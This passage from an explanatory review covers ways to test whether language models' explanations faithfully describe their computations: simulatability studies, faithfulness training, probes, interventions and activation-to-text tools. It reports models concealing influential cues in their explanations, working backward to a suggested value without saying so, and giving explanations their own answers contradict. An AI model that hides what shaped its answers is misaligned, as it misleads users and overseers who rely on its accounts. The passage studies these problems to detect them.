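| Mirror the profile and reverse the sign of u | changes sign | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 0 (fails) | 1 → 0 (fails) |

Doubling u exposes neither fault, and adding 1 exposes only the first. The mirrored profile, a jump from 0 to −1, exposes both.

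Relations can also distinguish a text that is correct from one that matches the model's solution. Suppose the model that halves the left-hand value returns a solution whose front speeds up from 0.5 to 1 after the addition, while its text gives speeds of 0.5 and 1.5. The text's speeds satisfy the relation but the solution's don't, so the text can't have come from measuring the front.

### Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

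An explanation that states a rule also implies what the model will answer to other questions. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered versions of the problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured it mainly by *precision*:

precision = correct predictions / altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer

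Suppose the model that halves the left-hand value explains that a shock moves at the average of the two values. For jumps from 1 to 0, 2 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, a reader would predict speeds of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The model answers 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, so the explanation's precision is 50%. With only the first two questions, it would have been 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured *generality*, which is higher when the questions an explanation covers are less alike.

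In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. Asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. On yes-or-no questions like this, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it. As a control, the researchers made a model justify the answer it hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012).

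High precision can still come from a reader who would have predicted the answer anyway. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining error an explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30% of the possible improvement. The study gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement or, in moral dilemmas, a choice between two actions. Five other models then predicted each model's answers to real cases that differed from the original in at most about two details. Average gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models, and from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead,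 citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

The study also tried a version of the shuffled-text baseline, replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the four other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. This seems reasonable, but the substituted explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. So most of the help to the predictors came from a sensible account of the case, which doesn't have to describe any particular model's computation.

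The gain also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and AI judges. On average, they raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it predicted more answers correctly without help. The results also depended on how the questions were altered. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that readers may rely on their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. For example, a physicist would predict a speed of 1.5 for the jump from 2 to 1 whatever the model had written.

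For numerical answers, a scientist can test the explanation with a program instead of a human reader. The scientist codes the rule exactly as the model states it, runs it on new inputs and compares the results with the model's answers. The rule comes from the explanation rather than from a formula fitted to the outputs. The program also can't fill gaps in the rule with outside knowledge, as a reader might. If the rule is too vague to code, that is also worth reporting.

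None of these studies asked for a numerical solution. The closest, by Limpijankit and colleagues, looked at free-form answers, whose exact wording can't be predicted. They checked how much of the information in an explanation also appeared in the model's answer to a new input, a share they call precision. In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical advice. It rose to 100% when they put the original explanation in the prompt for the new answer. The model could therefore follow its explanations, but for medical advice it often didn't unless they were in the prompt. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the measure suits tasks that depend on a skill better than those that depend on specific knowledge. Solving a family of equations seems closer to a skill.

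### Training for predictive explanations

Since a program can score simulatability automatically, researchers can also train models to increase it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for reasoning written before the answer. The model answers a question and an altered version of it. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the altered version. If the prediction is wrong, the first model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more likely to write reasoning that led to correct predictions and less likely to write reasoning that didn't. As a baseline, another simulator sees only the answer.

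Hase and Potts trained models separately on two kinds of altered question. In the first kind, the original question contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the altered version left it out. To score well, a model's reasoning had to show whether the hint had changed its answer. The score was √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)), where recall is the share of influential hints that the simulator detected. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% and false alarms stayed below 3%.

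In the second kind, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy on these questions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the baseline simulator also improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative.

Neither kind of training improved results on the other kind of question. Training on hints that favour an answer also hardly helped with hints against one. The score for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% on hints for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one.

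The first result might help a scientist. A model trained this way might disclose that a value the user suggested had shaped its derivation, which Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to do when it worked backward to a cosine. But the model could learn to disclose this without learning to state the rule it uses for shock speeds, which is more like the second kind of question. The training also rewards reasoning only for predicting answers, so a model that looks up averages in a table would receive full reward for reasoning that describes calculating them.

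### Different tests, different verdicts

If the existing tests all measured the same property, improving a model on one should improve it on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method they call FaithMATE. They had a model write several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. They then measured whether its scores on the other tests had improved.

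Four of the tests, following Lanham and colleagues, alter the working by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler, or paraphrasing it. Another, the *parametric* test, changes the model itself by making it unlearn the knowledge in one step of the working, then checks whether the answer changes.

Training on one of the four text tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because these two tests require opposite behaviour. The answer should change after a mistake but stay the same after a paraphrase, and a model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its working may change its answer in both cases.

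Training on the parametric test gave more consistent results, improving scores on tests of the text in 47 of 55 comparisons. However, FaithMATE describes this test as hard to apply to mathematics and code. Numbers and operators recur everywhere, so making a model forget the "2" in one step may disrupt unrelated calculations and still not remove the knowledge specific to that step. All the experiments used multiple-choice questions and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the average improvements were small, at 0.013 to 0.020 on scales with a maximum of 1.

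Parcalabescu and Frank had already found, without training any models, that the tests disagree. They ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" unless they know which test was used. For a numerical answer, a scientist should separately report agreement on wrong solutions, switching points and relations between runs, because averaging them would hide which one failed.

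### Agreement without a connection

Suppose two programs share only their input. One solves the Burgers equation with a sound numerical method, moving forward in small time steps. The other compares the two starting values and prints a sentence such as "A shock forms and moves at speed 0.5", using their average as the speed. Their outputs would agree in every run, switch at the same values and obey every relation in the table. A reader could use the second program's rule to predict new solutions perfectly. But the first program never averages the starting values to find a speed, so the printed sentence would be an unfaithful explanation of how it reached its solution.

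Shared errors would be stronger evidence of a connection, but they could have another cause. If a faulty input file swapped the left and right values, both programs would make the same mistake. The same could happen inside one network. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* notes that a large model trained to give answers and reasons could learn to do both well without relying on shared information. To rule this out, a scientist has to change a number inside the model and see whether the explanation changes with the answer.

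## How can changes inside the model test an explanation?

Researchers who can edit a model's hidden states can check whether a quantity named in an explanation affects the answer. They have used such edits to identify the likely numerical method in some small networks and to steer the output of much larger ones. But an edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the quantity, so the conclusion depends heavily on the controls.

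### Reading a quantity and changing it

Researchers usually start by training a probe to read a quantity, such as the speed of a shock, from the hidden states at one layer. If the probe still works on new problems, the hidden states contain the quantity in some form.

A network may never use, or even calculate, a quantity that a linear probe can read from its hidden state. Suppose the hidden state stores the two starting values of a Burgers jump, u_left and u_right, as separate entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1/2 and 1/2, the probe computes the average itself, so it would give the correct average even for the model from earlier sections that halves the left-hand value and ignores the right.

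An intervention can test whether the model uses the average to compute the speed. For a jump from 3 to 1, the probe reads an average of 2, while this model gives a speed of 1.5. If the researcher changes the stored right-hand value from 1 to 2, the probe reads 2.5. A model that uses the average would then give a speed of 2.5, but this one still gives 1.5.

Real networks rarely store a value in a single entry, so researchers edit a *direction* (a pattern of changes across many entries) or copy a hidden state from another run. Because either edit can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, a change in the output is weak evidence unless the explanation predicts that particular change.

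### Which method does a network use for a mass on a spring?

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, applied this approach to numerical methods. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring. Each network received the mass's position x and velocity v at equally spaced times and predicted the next pair. The motion obeys

x″ + 2γx′ + ω₀²x = 0

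where ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates and γ sets how quickly damping stops it. In the main experiment there was no damping, so γ = 0. If s stands for the pair (x, v), the equation becomes s′ = As, where A is a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). The researchers considered three ways to advance s by a time Δt.

| Method | How it calculates the next state | Intermediate quantity |
|---|---|---|
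| Linear multistep | combines the states and rates of change at several earlier times | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt·s + (AΔt)²·s/2 + (AΔt)³·s/6, and so on for a few terms | powers of AΔt |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)·s | e^(AΔt) |

The Taylor expansion approaches the matrix exponential as the number of terms grows, and the matrix exponential is exact for any time step. Suppose ω₀ = 1 and the mass starts at rest at x = 1. At time 1, its true position is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.5. At time 3, its true position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The time steps in the training data ranged up to a full oscillation, so a short expansion would have been far off on many of them.

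Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding that a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's intermediate quantity from the hidden states.
2. Networks that represent the quantity better also make better predictions.
3. The quantity accounts for almost all the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

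They call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. For the third, they ran the probe in reverse, predicting the hidden state from the quantity. This doesn't change the network, so it is really another correlation.

They developed the criteria on an easier task, in which 25 networks received pairs of numbers related by y = wx and had to predict y for a new x. The obvious intermediate quantity is w, but a network can predict y without calculating it. If x₁ = 2, y₁ = 1 and x₂ = 6, the network can calculate w = 1/2 and multiply it by 6, or calculate x₂/x₁ = 3 and multiply it by y₁. Both methods give y₂ = 3.

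For the fourth criterion, the researchers used the reverse probe to try to make every network behave as if w were 0.5. This fully succeeded in only 4 of the 25 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. Some networks represented w by its square, which is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, and their outputs after the edit reflected both values. The failures don't prove that the other networks ignored w, because the edit may have erased other information they needed or missed the place where they used w. Still, the edit often failed even though the formula was about the simplest a network could learn and the researchers could change any number inside the network.

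The results for the undamped spring were more encouraging.

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between probe score and network performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a hidden state's variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the edit | 44% | 44% | 72% |

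For the last row, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one generated from the intermediate quantity alone. Doing better than guessing is a weak test, but the edits based on the matrix exponential worked best by about a factor of ten. In a stricter test, they generated the hidden state for a different Δt and checked whether the network predicted the motion for that time step. The matrix exponential again worked best in the two networks they show, and changing ω₀ gave similar results.

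The probes alone would have made all three methods look plausible. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the quantities for the other two methods were by-products, so they built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. Probes could read the other quantities from these states about as well as from the real ones. So if a network like this came with a description saying that it summed a Taylor series, a successful probe for the terms would be poor evidence that the description was faithful.

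The evidence was much weaker for damped springs. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in a hidden state, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter. The networks may have used a method that wasn't on the list. Even for undamped springs, the experiments don't rule out that the networks used a second method alongside the matrix exponential.

### Steering larger physics models

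Later experiments have used much larger models but simpler edits. Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer from the research group Polymathic AI, predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) averaged Walrus's hidden states over flows with vortices and subtracted the average over smooth flows. Adding the resulting direction during a run made vortices appear in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them.

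Removing vortices is weaker evidence than adding them. Walrus predicts how each snapshot differs from the one before, so an edit that merely shrank those differences would keep the flow close to its smooth starting state, but this can't explain new vortices. The researchers also found a direction for speed, which made shock fronts in a simulated gas move faster or slower. The vortex direction even produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where no fluid rotates.

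The spirals could mean that Walrus has a general concept of rotation, or only that the direction adds spiral shapes to the output. Fear and colleagues themselves ask whether steering produces valid physics or a cosmetic change. They edited the last block before the model converts its hidden states into output, so the edit could influence little further computation. In one test, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure field, but simply reducing the vortices should have flattened it. They also report no comparison with random directions of the same size.

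Without interventions, the internal evidence for Walrus is hard to interpret. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, split one layer into 22,528 features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. They compared the features with enstrophy, which measures how strongly a fluid is rotating. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, well above the 0.30 expected from chance, but about 10% of the features passed that threshold, so passing it is weak evidence about any one of them. Features that followed a vortex at one moment often stopped doing so at the next.

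Two recent studies included controls, though neither fully settles whether the model uses the quantity. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steered three video-generating models that show a rolling ball. In videos where the ball rolled left, adding the direction that a probe had linked to rolling right reversed the ball in some videos from every model, while adding the leftward direction never did. However, the ball was already rolling left, so this control can't show whether adding an unrelated direction would also have reversed it.

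Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied small networks that each solve one equation, including the Burgers equation. They found features that tracked physical quantities, such as the steepness of the true solution, which marks a shock. Removing these features changed the solution in a smaller area than removing random ones. But the researchers edited the last hidden layer, and the solution u is a weighted sum of that layer's entries. Removing a feature with activity z(x, t) therefore changes the solution by

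Δu(x, t) = −c·z(x, t)

where c is a constant. The change must have the same shape as the feature's activity, so a feature active only near the shock can only change the solution there. The intervention confirms where the feature is active, but reveals little about how the network located the shock.

### A stricter standard for self-explanation

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, one computation produces the answer and another produces the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether the second computation uses what caused the answer. The questions were multiple choice, but the same controls would apply to numerical answers.

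Each of the 2,116 questions came with a cue stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The researcher then asked each model why it had chosen the option. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations gave the cue as a reason. A hidden state can influence a text that doesn't mention it, so an explanation that omits the cue doesn't show that the model ignored the cue while writing.

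Eftekharizadeh looked for that influence in three ways. The first was to search for a small set of network components that carried most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The components identified didn't stand out clearly enough from random components of the same kind. The second was to copy internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying states from a run whose cue named a different wrong option changed them by 0.189, so nearly all the change came from the copying itself, not from the specific cue.

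The third and main test used a direction fitted to the differences between hidden states under different cues. In Llama-3.2-3B, this direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95. Erasing it shifted the next-word probabilities by 0.28% of the amount that changing the cue itself would. This effect is tiny but clearly above zero, and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with a similar statistical pattern.

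The decisive control scrambled the labels recording which option each cue had named, then fitted a direction by the same procedure. Edits of similar size along this direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on correct cue labels. The control may be somewhat too strict, because both directions came from the same differences between hidden states and the scrambled one could still overlap with information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, and calls the control a stress test.

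Before examining the test questions, the researcher set three conditions. The direction's effect had to differ from zero, a control had to reproduce clearly less than half of that effect, and the control's effect had to be small. The table gives the results.

| Model | Cue's effect on the answer | Largest clear effect of the direction, as a share of really changing the cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
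| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | none | not established |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | about 0.01% | not established |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.28% | not established |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | about 0.05% | passes one of two tests |

The single pass came from replacing the cue's component with its value under a different cue. Erasing the component had no clear effect in that model. The pass is doubtful because the replacement changed the hidden state about 3 times as much as the scrambled control did and about 12 times as much as the random control did, and a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever it represents. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, so the effect could reflect agreement rather than the particular option named.

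A failed test means that the explanations' use of the cue is "not established", because the test covers only one kind of edit in one place. The researcher made each edit at a single position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to read. These layers were early, close to the words of the cue, and the network may use the information elsewhere, spread it across positions or store it in a form that editing a single direction misses. Showing that the explanations made no use of the cue would need much broader evidence.

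### A proposed test for a joint-output model

The same approach could test Negrini and colleagues' solver, which computes a solution and a description in separate branches after shared layers. A proposed experiment would transfer part of a hidden state from a shock problem into a rarefaction problem and record whether this changes the solution, the text, both or neither.

The researcher should fit a direction that separates shocks from rarefactions, transfer only the component of the hidden states along that direction, and keep this edit in place while the model writes the whole description. Copying every hidden state in a layer would reveal little, because the rest of the model would then run much as if the user had entered the shock problem.

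If every shock in the data came from a downward jump, the direction might represent only "the left value is higher". Two of the equations discussed earlier avoid this problem.

| Flux | Jump from 1 to 0 | Jump from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u²/2 | shock | rarefaction |
| sin u | rarefaction | shock |

Neither the flux nor the order of the values is enough on its own to identify a shock here. A linear probe can't identify a shock by adding separate signals for the two, so if the probe succeeds, the network has probably combined them itself.

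Suppose the researcher transfers the shock component into the problem with flux u²/2 and a jump from 0 to 1, where the solution should normally spread into a ramp. If the jump stays sharp instead, the numerical branch depends on the component.

| Solution | Text | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| changes to a jump | changes to "shock" | Both branches depend on the same internal information about the behaviour. |
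| changes to a jump | stays at "rarefaction" | The text gets its information from somewhere else. |
| stays a ramp | changes to "shock" | The component affects the description but isn't needed for the solution. |
| stays a ramp | stays at "rarefaction" | The edit missed, was too weak, or the network has another copy of the information. |

The last outcome would count as "not established". The first outcome would be the best evidence yet that such a description is linked to the solution, but it would apply only to the word "shock". If the text also included the claim that friction caused the shock, that claim would need its own test.

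This test needs several controls. A transfer from another rarefaction problem should leave both outputs largely unchanged. Edits of the same size along a direction fitted to scrambled labels would show how much any similar disturbance changes the outputs. For example, if the text switched to "shock" in 60 of 200 runs with the real direction and in 45 with the scrambled one, only the difference of 15 would support a link. The researcher should also test the reverse transfer, from rarefaction problems into shock problems, use a separate set of problems to choose the layer, and count nonsensical solutions as failures rather than changes.

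A similar transfer could test a numerical explanation. If the model wrote that a Burgers front moves at speed 2, the researcher could transfer the component for a speed of 3. In a faithful description, the stated speed would change to 3 along with the front's speed in the solution. The model would first need training to include speeds in its descriptions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes a test with a similar purpose, to find out whether a model's report and its behaviour share an internal cause.

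### Translating hidden states into sentences

Some newer tools describe hidden states in ordinary language, which could make it easier to decide what to edit. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* don't need a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to turn a hidden state h into a text z and a second to turn z back into a hidden state ĥ. Training reduces the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The second model used the texts to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

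A hidden state can be reconstructed well from a false description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify a hidden state and still wrongly describe what it does. If the first model wrote "rarefaction" for every shock and "shock" for every rarefaction, the second model could learn this code and reconstruct the states perfectly, although every sentence would be false. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice because training starts from real summaries of text and penalises the model for drifting too far, but smaller errors can still occur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often have the right theme but contain invented details.

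The researchers also tested some texts by changing the model's hidden state. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse and changed related words to match, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is much better evidence than reconstruction because it links the text's content to what the model does next.

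An explanation can more easily pass other checks without describing the computation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could pass some tests from the original input alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose harder cases, such as identifying an essay writer's native language. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B usually identified the language more accurately from descriptions of its hidden states than from the essay itself, so for that model the descriptions added something beyond the essay.

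Of these tests, the closest to numerical explanation is also by Bazzani and Mossing. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems with only a number, then translated its hidden state from just before the answer. A judge model checked whether each translation mentioned a plausible technique for the problem. The share of translations that mentioned one rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Even a high share would have shown only that the techniques were plausible, since the judge had no information about how the model had computed the number. Rewarding true statements near the end of training made the translations more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the translations vague.

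An explanation of a computation also has to identify causes, which these tools seldom do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined claims that some feature of a prompt drove a model's behaviour. Even where editing the feature did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims. None of the three internal tools tested predicted the effects of edits better than reading the conversation alone. Li and colleagues instead trained and scored their explainers on the measured results of interventions. This check is more direct, but it works only for questions that researchers can already answer by experiment.

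Improving the training can introduce new problems. Lek, Xia and colleagues found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that reconstruction training made texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. A different training signal kept the benefit and slowed the growth in false details. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can also make an activation oracle worse at the task it is trained on, leaving it unable to recognise particular concepts.

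A single hidden state also captures only one point in a calculation that takes place across layers. Hao is developing a tool meant to describe how a group of layers changes its input (*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*), but the work is unfinished.

Arithmetic would be a good test of all these tools, because researchers already know some of the intermediate results. For example, in the question about the month six months after August, a translation of the relevant hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B should include 14. If a researcher changed the 14 to 13 and converted the text back into a hidden state, the model should output January.
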